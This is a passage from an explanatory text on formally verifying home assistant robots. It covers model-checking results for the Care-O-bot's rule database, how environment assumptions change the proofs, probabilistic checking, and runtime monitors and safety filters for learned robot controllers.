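| Safety: something bad never happens | The robot never lowers its tray while there is something on it. | □¬(lower_tray ∧ ¬tray_empty) |
| Liveness: something good happens eventually | The robot gives a medicine reminder at some point. | ◇medicine_reminder |
| Fairness: a request that keeps coming keeps getting a response | If the doorbell keeps ringing, day after day, the robot keeps answering it. | □◇doorbell_ring ⇒ □◇door_answered |

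A safety property can fail at a definite moment, such as when the cup slides off the tray. A liveness property fails only over an endless run, so its counterexample ends in a loop. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that gave its first reminder after ten years would still satisfy the formula in the table. Timed logics can set one, for example with ◇[0,5], which means "within five units of time", but richer logics are usually harder to check.

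### The Care-O-bot's rules

The University of Hertfordshire's test home, the Robot House, had a database of 31 default behaviours for the Care-O-bot. Gainer's computer science dissertation, *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, reprints the whole set in about 155 lines. The conditions in these rules depend on either flags or sensor readings. For instance, the house detects the doorbell and the television from the electricity they draw.

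Priority decides which behaviour runs. Resetting the medicine flags has the highest priority (90), followed by checking the doorbell (80), answering it (70), the open fridge (60), the medicine reminder (50) and trips around the house (40). Once started, behaviours with a priority of 60 or above run to the end, while those from 10 to 50 can be interrupted. The remaining 12 have priority zero and run only when another behaviour calls them.

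"Answering" the door is a modest service. The robot says "Doorbell" and waits five seconds.

The robot schedules the fridge behaviour when the door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the user has not yet been alerted. It then goes through seven steps. The right-hand column shows how the model changes at each step.

| Step | What the robot does | What changes in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
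| 1 | Turns its light yellow | light = yellow |
| 2 | Goes to the living room | location = livingroom |
| 3 | Turns its light white | light = white |
| 4 | Says that the fridge door is open | say = fridge_door_open |
| 5 | Cancels any trip to the charger, table or sofa | three goal flags = false |
| 6 | Offers two choices on its screen | gui_choice = set_gotoKitchen or set_waitHere |
| 7 | Notes that it has told the user | goal_fridge_user_alerted = true |

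Another behaviour sets the flag back to false after five minutes, so the robot repeats the announcement if the door is still open.

### From rules to a model

Dixon and colleagues translated the rules into NuSMV's input language by hand. Each state of their model records the value of every flag, the readings from the house, and properties of the robot such as its location, light and speech. Three other variables record which behaviour the robot has scheduled, which one it is executing, and which step it has reached. Each step in the table above is one transition. The path splits in two at step 6 because the person may choose either option.

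Priorities become a list of cases, with the most urgent behaviour at the top, and NuSMV takes the first case whose condition holds. The doorbell, the television, the sofa and the fridge door can change at any moment, in any combination. (*Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* describes a different model of the same robot, written in the language Brahms.)

Dixon and colleagues modelled time coarsely. They left out delays of a minute or less, including the fridge's 30-second delay. For a television rule with a one-hour condition, they used a clock with five values, a quarter of an hour apart. They simplified because of state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as variables are added. Each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so 20 of them allow over a million combinations. The finished model had 130,593 reachable states,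 meaning combinations that the robot and the house can get into from their starting state.

### The seven results

| Property | Result | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. If the fridge is open and the user has not been alerted, the robot eventually goes to the living room and then says so. | False | 11.1 |
| 2. The same, if the robot has already scheduled the fridge behaviour. | True | 12.3 |
| 3. If the person selects "go to the kitchen" on the screen, the robot eventually gets there. | False | 7.7 |
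| 4. The same, if the robot also schedules the trip at some point. | False | 9.3 |
| 5. If someone is on the sofa, the television is on and the robot's TV-watching goal has been off for an hour, it eventually comes over and suggests watching together. | False | 11.6 |
| 6. If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the matching flag then becomes true. | True | 6.4 |
| 7. If the conditions for the fridge behaviour hold during a trip to the kitchen, the robot drops the trip in the next state (unless it is moving its tray). | True | 6.9 |

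All seven checks together took just over a minute on an ordinary desktop computer. A property is "true" if it holds in every run of the model and "false" if at least one run breaks it. A "false" result doesn't show how often the property would be broken in a real house.

### The open fridge, worked by hand

With shortened names, property 1 is:

□((fridge_open ∧ ¬alerted) ⇒ ◇(in_living_room ∧ ◇says_fridge_open))

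To refute it, we need only one run in which the fridge is open, the user has not been alerted, and the announcement never comes. Dixon and colleagues had switched off NuSMV's counterexamples when they timed the checks, but it's easy to construct one from the rules (ignoring the short delays, as the model does):

| State | The house | The robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Fridge shut, doorbell silent | Stands at its charger |
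| 1 | Someone opens the fridge, and the doorbell rings | Has two behaviours to choose from: checking the bell (80) and the fridge (60) |
| 2 | Fridge open | Checks the bell and sets the flag for answering it |
| 3 | Fridge open | Answers the bell (70) before the fridge (60), and says "Doorbell" |
| 4 | The person shuts the fridge and goes to the door | Waits |
| 5 | Fridge shut, doorbell silent | Clears the doorbell flag |
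| 6, repeated for ever | Fridge shut, doorbell silent | Blinks its light, with nothing to announce |

Property 1 is false because its conditions hold in state 1 but the robot never makes the announcement. This is not a malfunction, since the fridge is shut and a robot that came over to say it was open would be a nuisance. The designer learns from this run that the requirement was too strong.

A more worrying run breaks the same property when the fridge stays open and the doorbell never stops ringing. The bell behaviours, at priorities 80 and 70, always come before the fridge, and the milk goes off. A jammed bell button or a stuck sensor could cause this in a real home, and the robot would then also never get to the medicine reminder at 50. A designer who saw this run might limit how often the bell can take precedence within an hour.

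The designer can also weaken the requirement so that it excludes both runs:

□((□fridge_open ∧ ◇□¬doorbell ∧ ¬alerted) ⇒ ◇says_fridge_open)

The formula means that if the fridge stays open and the bell eventually stops ringing for good, the robot will eventually announce that the fridge is open. This should be true of the Care-O-bot's rules, because once the bell has stopped, nothing else with a higher priority can delay the announcement forever.

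Property 2 adds one condition, that the robot has already scheduled the fridge behaviour:

□((fridge_open ∧ ¬alerted ∧ fridge_behaviour_scheduled) ⇒ ◇(in_living_room ∧ ◇says_fridge_open))

This time the proof has to cover every run. The fridge behaviour isn't interruptible, so the model can only move from each of its steps to the next. The doorbell may ring and the person may shut the fridge, but neither changes the order of the steps. Step 2 puts the robot in the living room, and step 4 makes the announcement. Every run that reaches the scheduled state therefore reaches the announcement, so the property is true.

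The proof implies that if the person shuts the fridge while the robot is on its way, the robot will still arrive and say that the fridge is open.

### Trips that never arrive

Properties 3 and 4 matter more to a household because the robot may never carry out an order a person has given it. Property 3 can fail because the robot never starts the trip. Property 4 applies only once the trip has started, but it still fails because almost anything can interrupt a trip at priority 40.

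Judging by the rules, this seems less serious than it sounds. The flag that requests a trip to the kitchen stays true until the robot arrives, so an interrupted trip can run again afterwards. The robot stays away for ever only if other behaviours keep running first. However, an open fridge cancels a trip to the sofa, because step 5 of the fridge behaviour clears the flag for that trip, and the person has to ask again. The same step cancels a trip to the charger, which could leave the robot with a flat battery if nobody noticed.

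These details are easy to miss because each rule looks sensible when read alone. Dixon warns that flags need particular care in behaviours the robot can interrupt.

### How much the study found

All seven results matched Dixon and colleagues' predictions, so the study is better evidence that the method works on a real rule database than that it finds unknown faults. The group did find one small bug, a wrongly set flag, but Dixon says they found it by reading the rules. Writing a formal model forces people to read the rules very closely, a benefit that doesn't require a model checker.

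The choice of properties also limited what the checks could find. Most of the properties concern how the robot prioritises and interrupts behaviours, and Dixon says it would have been better to check whether the robot fulfils its purpose. For example, in the database that Gainer reprints, a setting prevents the robot from scheduling the five o'clock medicine reminder on its own, and no other behaviour calls it, so the robot would never say that it was time for the medicine. Someone may have switched the reminder off deliberately, perhaps for an experiment. If not, checking the property "eventually, the robot says that it is time for the medicine" would have exposed the problem.

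A proof can also be wrong about the robot because the model doesn't match it. After the study, the group learned from discussions about the robot that behaviours with equal priority can interrupt each other, which the model did not allow. The three true results don't seem to depend on this, since two concern behaviours that cannot be interrupted and the third concerns an interruption by a higher priority, but a proof about two trips that both have priority 40 might well have been wrong.

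### Why decisions and not movement

Model checking of this type needs a finite number of states. It suits the decision layer because each flag is either true or false and the robot has six named locations. Positions, speeds and distances vary continuously, so the method does not suit the robot's movement. Dixon and colleagues argue that verification should work at a suitable level of abstraction, which for them means checking the robot's decisions rather than its low-level movement.

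In the model, "go to the living room" always succeeds in one step. The proof of Property 2 shows that the robot will decide to go there and speak, but not that it will get past a chair in the corridor or avoid hitting someone on the way. Other proof methods can handle continuous motion. Luckcuck and colleagues list work that uses a logic for systems with both continuous and discrete behaviour to verify the navigation of a ground vehicle and the control of a surgical robot.

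Property 6 has a similar limit. It links the tray to the flag that records its position, but the "physical" tray is itself a variable in the model, which includes no motor that could jam. The rule for lowering the tray requires the flag "tray is empty" to be true, so the safety property about the tray should hold as far as the flag is concerned. But none of the 31 behaviours sets that flag to false, so something outside the rules has to detect an object on the tray, such as a cup of tea, and update the flag.

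### Translating the rules automatically

Translating the rules by hand is slow, can introduce mistakes, and has to be repeated for each new set of rules. For example, the published diagram of the fridge behaviour ends with the "user alerted" flag false, although the rule sets it to true. Gainer therefore wrote CRutoN, a program that turns the rule database into input for NuSMV (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017).

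The main difficulty was the rules' lack of a fixed grammar. People had typed them in something close to English, with spelling mistakes such as "AnserDoorBell". CRutoN uses one file of sentence patterns and another that identifies the important words in each pattern. For example, it matches "SET GOAL-gotoCharger TO false" to the pattern "SET … TO …" and reads the first gap as the name of a flag and the second as its new value. It records each behaviour's conditions, actions, priority and interruptibility in an intermediate form, which it then uses to write the NuSMV model. It can also match names that differ only by a likely spelling mistake.

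When Gainer ran CRutoN on the Care-O-bot's rules, it needed human help once, for a behaviour with no conditions. Checking all seven properties gave the same results as with the handwritten model. CRutoN can also include the short delays that the handwritten model left out. To represent "open for more than 30 seconds", it adds a counter that advances while the door is open and resets to zero when the door shuts. The user chooses how many seconds each state represents, and fewer seconds per state make the model more precise but larger.

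CRutoN also translated a second set of Hertfordshire rules after Gainer added patterns for the new kinds of sentence. Dixon acknowledges that the approach does not transfer easily to other control systems. A controller trained on data, for example, has no list of rules to translate.

Where a robot does have such rules, automatic translation could help after the robot is installed in a home. The Hertfordshire system let residents add their own behaviours, such as a two o'clock reminder to watch a favourite programme, and gave them all priority zero. Dixon suggests checking each new rule for conflicts as the resident enters it, though this would need a better treatment of time. A resident who typed "If it is 2pm remind me to take my medicine" could then learn immediately that almost everything else the robot does would take priority over the reminder.

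## How much does such a proof depend on assumptions about the home?

In the NuSMV model, a Care-O-bot that someone sends to the kitchen may never get there. Earlier in 2014, the same researchers had proved in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014) that it always does. They started from the same 31 rules in that paper, but used a different model checker and left out the rules' priorities and interruptions. The most important difference was the environment model, the part of a formal model that describes what people, sensors and the house may do.

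### The house with a silent doorbell

Webster and colleagues wrote their model in Brahms, a language for describing people and machines that work together, which NASA has used for teams of astronauts and robots. A Brahms model consists of agents, each with its own beliefs and if-then rules. The agents in this model are the robot, the resident, the house (which holds the sensor readings) and a clock. The Care-O-bot's rules already looked much like Brahms rules, so most carried over one to one. A translation program then turned the model into input for SPIN, a model checker.

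The modelled day runs from noon to 6 p.m. At each step the resident watches television, moves to the living room, moves to the kitchen, sends the robot to either room, or does nothing. SPIN examines every sequence of these choices. It found that four properties hold:

- If the robot believes that the person has told it to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the robot believes that the person has told it to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
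- If someone is on the sofa and the television draws more than 10 watts, the robot eventually comes over and asks about watching together.
- If the time is 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the medicine is due.

Each check took 20 to 31 seconds on a laptop and covered at least 652,573 states.

The medicine property does not guarantee a reminder, because its formula is also true of a robot that knows the medicine is due and says nothing. The group's follow-up paper, *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, nevertheless describes the property as showing that the robot will always remind the person at five.

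Close counterparts of the kitchen and television properties are false in the NuSMV model. Dixon and colleagues explain that in the Brahms model the resident is the only source of unpredictability and the doorbell never rings, so events can trigger only one of the robot's behaviours at a time. The Brahms model also leaves out the robot's priorities and interruptions. The published extracts give lowering the tray and watching television the same priority, 10, although the database gives them 0 and 30. In the NuSMV model, the bell can ring while the robot is on its way to the kitchen, and the robot then abandons the trip.

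| | Brahms model, checked with SPIN | NuSMV model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can change unpredictably | One resident's choice among six options | Doorbell, television, sofa and fridge, in any combination |
| Doorbell | Never rings | May ring at every moment |
| Priorities and interruptions | Left out | Included |
| A robot sent to the kitchen gets there | True | False |
| Reachable states | 652,573 or more | 130,593 |

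Both answers are correct for their own models, because "always" covers only the runs that a model allows. A property that holds in a permissive environment also holds in any stricter one, which only removes runs, but the reverse does not follow. A "true" from the Brahms model therefore applies only to a house as quiet as the modelled one, while a "false" from the NuSMV model may come from a run that no real house would produce, such as a bell that rings forever. Dixon suggests a model between the two that tracks where the person is and lets the sofa become occupied only when the person is near it.

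Engineers can also write the assumption into the property. With the silent bell included, the kitchen result would read:

□¬doorbell ⇒ □(told_to_go_to_kitchen ⇒ ◇in_kitchen)

In plain English, the guarantee is that if the doorbell never rings, the robot eventually gets to the kitchen whenever someone sends it there. This wording makes it clear that the guarantee doesn't cover a house with visitors.

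### Three more realistic residents

A real resident does far more than choose among six options, so the group improved the environment model for the follow-up paper. They first extended the original scenario to 9 p.m. and checked it again. Then they recorded one person living in the Robot House for about four days and 11 hours. The house's 59 sensors produced a log of 569 entries, each marking the start or end of an activity. Some entries were inferred. For example, the system recorded that someone was asleep if they were in bed and the bedroom lamp had been off for five seconds.

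The first refinement replays this log exactly, with each event at its recorded time. The group could check only the first 21 hours, because the translated model of the full log needed more than the 255 distinct names that SPIN permits in one declaration. The replay leaves the resident no choices, so the check covers a single run and is a weak proof about the home. It is more useful as a test of the model. The group points out that one could compare the modelled robot with what the real robot did in those 21 hours, and a mismatch would reveal an error in the model.

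The second refinement lets the resident choose freely among 26 activities, 22 of them from the log. The third lets activities overlap, since someone who is eating may also be sitting in the dining area and taking medicine. The group treated each combination that occurred in the log as a single activity, which gave 133 activities. All four properties held in every version.

| Environment model | Resident's options | States | Time per property |
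| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scenario, noon to 9 p.m. | 6 | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 seconds |
| Replay of the first 21 hours | 1 | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 seconds |
| Free choice of activities | 26 | 1.12 to 1.30 million | 104 to 111 seconds |
| Overlapping activities | 133 | 4.25 to 4.59 million | 14 to 15 minutes |

The last model is more realistic, but its overlaps between activities come from four and a half days of one person's life. In principle, 26 activities that can each be on or off could combine in 2²⁶ (about 67 million) ways. If this resident never left the house with food on the stove during those days, the proof doesn't cover that situation.

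In some runs with overlapping activities, the resident takes medicine with a meal before five o'clock. The medicine property still holds in these runs, so the robot still comes to believe at five that the medicine is due. If the earlier tablet was the five o'clock dose, the robot may prompt a second dose while meeting its requirement. SPIN can't detect this problem because the requirement itself is wrong.

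The paper argues that each of the four models gives some assurance and that together they give more, but this is true only for assumptions that differ between the models. All four use the same translation of the robot's rules, so if that translation leaves out interruptions, matching results from the models are no evidence about interruptions. Many of the added activities, such as using the bathroom or making a hot drink, don't seem to trigger any of the robot's rules. Letting the doorbell ring once during a trip would have been a harder test of the kitchen property.

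### Why the states multiply

Adding a yes-or-no variable to a model can double the number of states, and a variable with more values can multiply it further. For example, a model that tracks nine hours, six robot locations, the doorbell and the fridge door can have up to 9 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 216 states. Adding a resident with 26 possible activities raises the maximum to 5,616. Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, describe this exponential growth as the main drawback of model checking.

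The number of runs grows even faster. With six options an hour for nine hours, there are 6⁹ possible days, or about 10 million. With 26 options there are more than 5 trillion. SPIN doesn't have to follow each one separately, because different histories often lead to the same state. For example, the house may end up the same whether the resident cooks before or after watching television. But every flag that records a past event, such as "the robot has already asked about the television", makes some of these histories end in different states, which SPIN then has to follow separately.

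Adding a second resident would require much more computation. If both people could choose freely among the 26 activities, the model could grow from 1.12 million states to as many as 29 million, more than six times the size of the largest model the group checked.

A model with more states is not necessarily more realistic. The house is less predictable in the NuSMV model than in the original Brahms model, but the NuSMV model has only a fifth as many states. Dixon and colleagues attribute the smaller number to their direct translation, which avoided Brahms features that the robot's rules didn't need, and to leaving out short delays.

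### What all the Brahms models still assumed

The refinements made the resident's day more varied but left several other assumptions in place:

- Sensors are perfect. If something is true in the model, every agent believes it. In a real house, a heavy bag on the sofa could register as a person.
- Beliefs stand in for facts. The kitchen property ends with the robot believing that it is in the kitchen, so a lost robot that mistook the hall for the kitchen would satisfy the formula. Only the assumption of perfect sensors rules this out.
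- Actions succeed, as in the NuSMV model. Lowering the tray is just a short wait followed by a change in the robot's beliefs.
- There is one resident. The group claims assurance only for a single person in the Robot House. In a couple's home, one person could send the robot to the sofa while the other was waiting for it in the kitchen.

In the original scenario, the resident also always accepts the robot's offer to watch television together. Webster and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They say that trusting the results requires checking the models of the robot and its environment against reality, through simulation and tests with people.

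### What compression costs

The follow-up study also used hash compression, which saves memory with a small loss of certainty. A model checker records the states it has visited so that it doesn't explore them again. With hash compression, SPIN stores a short numerical fingerprint of each state instead of the full description. Occasionally two different states have the same fingerprint. SPIN then treats the new state as already visited and skips it, along with any states reachable only from it. If the only faulty run passes through the skipped state, SPIN reports no errors.

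If fingerprints of *b* bits behave like random numbers, *n* states will produce about *n*²/2^(*b*+1) matching pairs on average. With 4.5 million states and 64-bit fingerprints, the chance of even one match is about one in two million. With 32-bit fingerprints, the expected number of matches is more than 2,000. The paper doesn't state the length it used. Compression mainly weakens a result of "no errors", because an engineer can check a counterexample by replaying the run.

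In the follow-up paper, the number of states for the kitchen property fell from 652,573 to 302,160, even though the original scenario became three hours longer. The group attributes the lower use of computing resources to hash compression. Compression normally reduces the memory needed for each state, and it lowers the number of states only by skipping some. Other changes to the model seem a more likely explanation for such a large drop, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

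Engineers can often make the risk of skipping states small. *Fast and Accurate Bitstate Verification for SPIN* (Dillinger and Manolios, 2004) studied a more extreme form of compression that stores only a few bits per state. In one example, computing one more hash value for each state cut the probability of missing any states from 99% to under 3%. With long fingerprints, the risk from compression is negligible compared with the risk that an event in the home breaks the proof's assumptions, such as somebody ringing the doorbell.

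### Replacing "always" with a probability

If a sensor can fail, many useful properties are no longer always true. Suppose the resident is in the living room at five o'clock and the robot gives the medicine reminder only after a sensor detects them. The robot checks up to three times, and each check detects the resident with probability 0.9. Because all three checks can fail, ordinary model checking reports that "the robot eventually gives the reminder" is false. This result is correct, but it doesn't distinguish this robot from one that hardly ever gives the reminder.

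Probabilistic model checking computes how likely the property is to hold. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probability that the robot gives the reminder, calculated just before each check. At the last check, *p*₃ = 0.9. Before that, the robot either succeeds immediately or moves on to the next check:

*p*₂ = 0.9 + 0.1 × *p*₃ = 0.99

*p*₁ = 0.9 + 0.1 × *p*₂ = 0.999

An engineer can ask for the probability itself or set a threshold, such as P≥0.99[◇reminder], which means that the robot gives the reminder with at least 99% probability. This robot, at 99.9%, meets the threshold but has only a 69% chance of going a year without missing a reminder (0.999³⁶⁵).

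The calculation assumes that each check fails independently of the others. If a blanket covers the sensor on one day in 20 and makes all three checks fail, the probability falls to 0.95 × 0.999, or about 94.9%. The resident then misses about 19 reminders a year instead of one every two or three years.

| Assumption about the sensor | Is the reminder certain? | Probability of a reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
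| Perfect | Yes | 100% |
| Misses 1 check in 10, independently | No | 99.9% |
| The same, but covered on 1 day in 20 | No | 94.9% |

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) applies the method to BERT 2, a robot that hands objects to a person. The researchers used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and gave the robot's gaze sensor separate probabilities for correct detections, missed detections and false alarms. PRISM calculated that a handover would succeed with probability 0.9001457729154516. When the researchers added the gripper's failure rate, measured in experiments, the probability fell to 88.2%. Adding motion-planning failures reduced it to 88.0%. The 16 decimal places in the first result did not show how accurate it was, because the model had omitted gripper failures.

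Probabilities can also help designers decide what to require of a robot. Morse and colleagues modelled a home as a grid of seven by seven squares, shared by a robot and a person with memory loss who moves at random. The robot has to attend to the person without colliding with them or running out of battery. Six speed limits and ten time limits give 60 possible specifications, and PRISM can calculate the chance of success under each. A designer can then see how much faster the robot would have to move, or how much longer the person would have to wait, to reach a given probability of success.

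The results are a limit on what is possible, not a prediction for a particular robot. PRISM calculates them for a robot that makes the best available choice at every step, starting from the least favourable position, so a real controller could do worse. Random movement is also a crude model of memory loss. A confused person may go to the front door repeatedly, and a robot that planned for random wandering would be badly prepared for this.

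Probabilistic models can also become too large. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes a PRISM model that a program generated from a more readable design. The model was larger than the researchers had expected, and they stress that engineers still have to choose the right level of detail.

### Is a proof with so many assumptions worth having?

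One defence of formal verification is that engineers must state their assumptions to build the model. A successful test in the Robot House also depends on who was there, how the sensors behaved and whether the bell rang, but the test report may mention none of this. Other people can inspect and change the assumptions in a formal model. The two Care-O-bot studies support this view, since Dixon and colleagues could trace the conflicting results to specific differences between the models.

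However, a model makes visible only what its builders put into it. The model in the Brahms study has no ringing doorbell, but no formula states this, so a reader who saw only the four "true" results would not know it. Webster and colleagues did list a ringing doorbell among possible improvements, but the conflict became clear only when the group built a more permissive model. The defence therefore holds best where engineers check each property in more than one environment and publish the assumptions with the result.

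Model checking can also be useful for finding faults, regardless of how far its "true" results can be trusted. *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, a collection by Pakonen updated in May 2026, presents design faults found with NuSMV in real industrial instrumentation and control projects. An engineer can examine each counterexample and decide whether it could happen. The collection is good evidence that the method works on control logic, although such systems do not usually have to handle a household's visitors and pets.

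A proof about a home robot seems worth having if the buyer or assessor treats it as a conditional promise. A family can compare "the robot comes when called, provided that nothing more urgent keeps interrupting it" with their own home, whereas "the robot always comes when called" is misleading. Engineers can also have the installed robot check some of the stated conditions as it works, for instance by reporting a doorbell that has been ringing for ten minutes.

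## What can be guaranteed when a learned model controls the robot?

All the proofs about the Care-O-bot start from its 31 written rules. A learned controller, which engineers train on data, has no such rules, and nobody can yet prove that one will behave safely in a home. Engineers can instead surround it with parts they understand, such as a planner, a monitor or a filter on its commands, and prove properties of those parts. The resulting guarantees are narrow, and they work much better for keeping a distance from people than for noticing that a bottle of tablets is within a baby's reach.

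### From a spoken request to movement

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a current system from Google DeepMind. It combines a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns words and images into motor commands. One example request to the humanoid Apollo 2 is to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The process goes roughly like this:

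1. The microphone and cameras send sound and video to the planner.
2. The planner splits the request into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
3. It passes one step at a time to the VLA as text.
4. The VLA combines the text with the latest camera images and outputs motor commands.
5. The robot moves a little, the cameras take new images, and the VLA computes the next commands.
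6. The planner checks the video to see whether the step is finished, and then passes on the next one.

Mistakes can enter at every step. For example, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports a test of whether the planner could tell how far a task had progressed. The planner chose the right one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, for 57.4% of video frames.

Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation from Brown University, explains how such a controller learns its movements. People demonstrate a task, which produces many pairs of an observation *o* (mainly camera images) and the action *a* that the demonstrator took. Training then adjusts the controller's internal numbers, *θ*, to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. It does this by minimising

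*L*(*θ*) = −E[log *π*_θ(*a* | *o*)]

where *π*_θ(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the controller gives to action *a* after observation *o*, and E is the average over the demonstrations.

A robot can often move in several good ways. For example, it can reach around a vase from the left or the right, but the average of the two paths hits the vase. Many controllers therefore pick one path at random, by starting from random numbers and refining them in several passes into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, looks again and generates a new sequence.

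This leaves nothing to translate into a model checker. In a VLA, a behaviour like the Care-O-bot's fridge warning would be spread across a huge number of parameters. Treating the whole network as one rule doesn't help much, because a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10^362,500 possible values, compared with about 130,000 states in the Care-O-bot model. To prove that the robot never shuts a door on a cat, someone would also have to define "cat in the path of the door" in terms of pixels. Existing proofs about neural networks mostly cover small networks and narrow properties.

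Training a robot on good demonstrations doesn't guarantee that it will act correctly. Quartey points out that an early mistake can take the robot into a situation the demonstrator rarely encountered, where another mistake is more likely.

### Translating the request into temporal logic

One remedy is to turn the request into a formula and plan against it. Quartey's system LIMP takes an instruction in ordinary language, together with a map and images that the robot collected earlier. A language model translates the instruction into temporal logic. For "bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard", the formula is roughly

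◇(near_toy ∧ ◇(pick_up_toy ∧ ◇(near_whiteboard ∧ ◇release_toy)))

Vision models then find the toy and the whiteboard on the map. For each stage of the task, the planner marks the places that would advance it and those that would violate the instruction, and plans a path that treats the forbidden places as obstacles.

The guarantee is that the plan satisfies the formula, provided that the map is right and the robot's skills work as described. Quartey stresses that this is different from a guarantee that the formula says what the user meant. Suppose someone says "let me finish eating, then bring me my tablets", and the translation is

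◇(meal_finished ∧ ◇tablets_delivered)

A plan to bring the tablets both before and after the meal satisfies this formula, so it counts as correct even though the person may take a double dose. The translation should also have included ¬tablets_delivered U meal_finished, where U means "until", so that the robot delivers no tablets before the meal is over.

Quartey and his co-authors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared it with a language model that chooses a sequence of skills (NLMap-SayCan) and one that writes a control program (Code as Policies). They counted a plan as successful if it met all the instruction's requirements.

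| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code as Policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex or indirect language | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple requests | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order of events | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Order of events and spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

Overall, LIMP succeeded on about 79% of the instructions, NLMap-SayCan on 63% and Code as Policies on 55%. Formulas help when the order of events matters, but they help less when the request leaves out information, as when a person who likes fruit asks for "something I would like".

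About a fifth of LIMP's plans still failed, because the guarantee doesn't cover translation or object recognition. For instructions with a complex order of events, LIMP put its subgoals in the intended order only 76% of the time. LIMP used a 2023 version of GPT-4. A current language model would probably translate better, but it could not correct a vision model that mistook one toy for another.

LIMP can also read its interpretation back to the user in plain English and ask for corrections, a step the table leaves out. This is a sensible check, but it catches an omission only if the user notices it. Most people would accept "First the meal, then the tablets" without noticing that anything was missing.

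The plan also assumes that nothing in the home has moved since the robot made its map. In another of Quartey's studies, a simulated robot moved a ball from under a table to a spot beside a conifer. With a second plan made from the old map, the robot would have looked for the ball 3.7 metres from its new position. His system REALM updates the map after each planned action, and in the updated map the ball was within 2 centimetres of its planned position. But the images after the move were synthetic, so the study didn't test what happens if the robot drops the ball on the way.

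### A runtime monitor with a simple fallback

While the robot is operating, a runtime monitor checks the sensor readings and the commands that the learned controller proposes. If a command would break a stated condition, the monitor blocks it or hands control to a fallback, such as a short program that brakes the robot smoothly and holds it still.

The Care-O-bot safety property □¬(lower_tray ∧ ¬tray_empty) means that the robot must never lower its tray unless the tray is empty. A monitor could block the command to lower the tray whenever a weight sensor under it reads more than 20 grams. The property then holds whatever the learned controller does, provided the sensor is right, the monitor acts in time, and the fallback is safe in every situation where it might take over. Engineers can test or model-check the monitor and the fallback, which are small programs, without analysing the neural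 network.

Monitors work well for safety properties like this one. For a liveness property such as "the robot eventually brings the tablets", the engineer has to add a deadline, because without one the monitor could never report a violation.

The fallback is often the harder part. Stopping is safe for a slow robot in the middle of a room, but not for one that has just put a pan of oil on a lit burner. A humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that monitors of this kind abort the task and struggle when the request is harmless but the danger develops during the work. In the kitchen, the robot should usually turn off the burner before it stops, which takes a more capable fallback that needs more verification.

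The monitor also depends on information about the robot and its surroundings. A weight sensor can establish that something is on the tray, but detecting that a child is near the stove usually requires another learned model. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests vision-language models in this role and proposes a detector that balances speed against accuracy. Timing matters because the robot may be moving. In Hansen and Xu's tests, the Gemini planner's estimate of when a key event occurred in a video was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 48 centimetres.

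Alternatively, the controller itself can predict facts such as "the door is open". Quartey's PACTS trains a skill to generate these predictions together with its movements. In a simulated block-pushing task, the best version predicted the facts with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for a separate predictor. When the experimenters closed a door mid-task, the system detected the change and reopened the door. Results on two more realistic tasks were mixed. PACTS could be useful for planning, but it is a weak basis for a safety monitor because the same network produces the predictions and the movements, so both may be wrong at the same time.

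Google DeepMind's documents show the difference between a useful safety behaviour and a guarantee. Hansen and Xu report that the planner halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only when the area is clear. But *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company also tells users in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. A company that wanted to sell a care robot built on this planner would have to get its safety guarantees from somewhere else.

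### A filter that keeps the robot inside a safe set

A safety filter can step in more gently than a monitor, by changing the learned controller's commands only as much as necessary. The engineer defines a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy the control barrier condition:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The constant *α* sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe set. The filter lets *h* decrease quickly when it is large but not at all when it is zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. At each moment, the filter picks the allowed command closest to the one the learned controller requested.

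Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a person who is standing still, at *v* = 0.8 metres per second. It can brake at up to *b* = 1 m/s² and has to stop at least 0.5 metres away. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*), or 0.32 metres. If *d* is the distance to the person, a suitable function is

*h* = *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/(2*b*)

If the robot accelerates at *u*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*), and the condition becomes

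*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

With *α* = 2 per second, the filter sets these limits for a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second:

| Distance to the person | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.50 m | 0.68 m | +0.70 m/s² |
| 1.00 m | 0.18 m | −0.55 m/s² |
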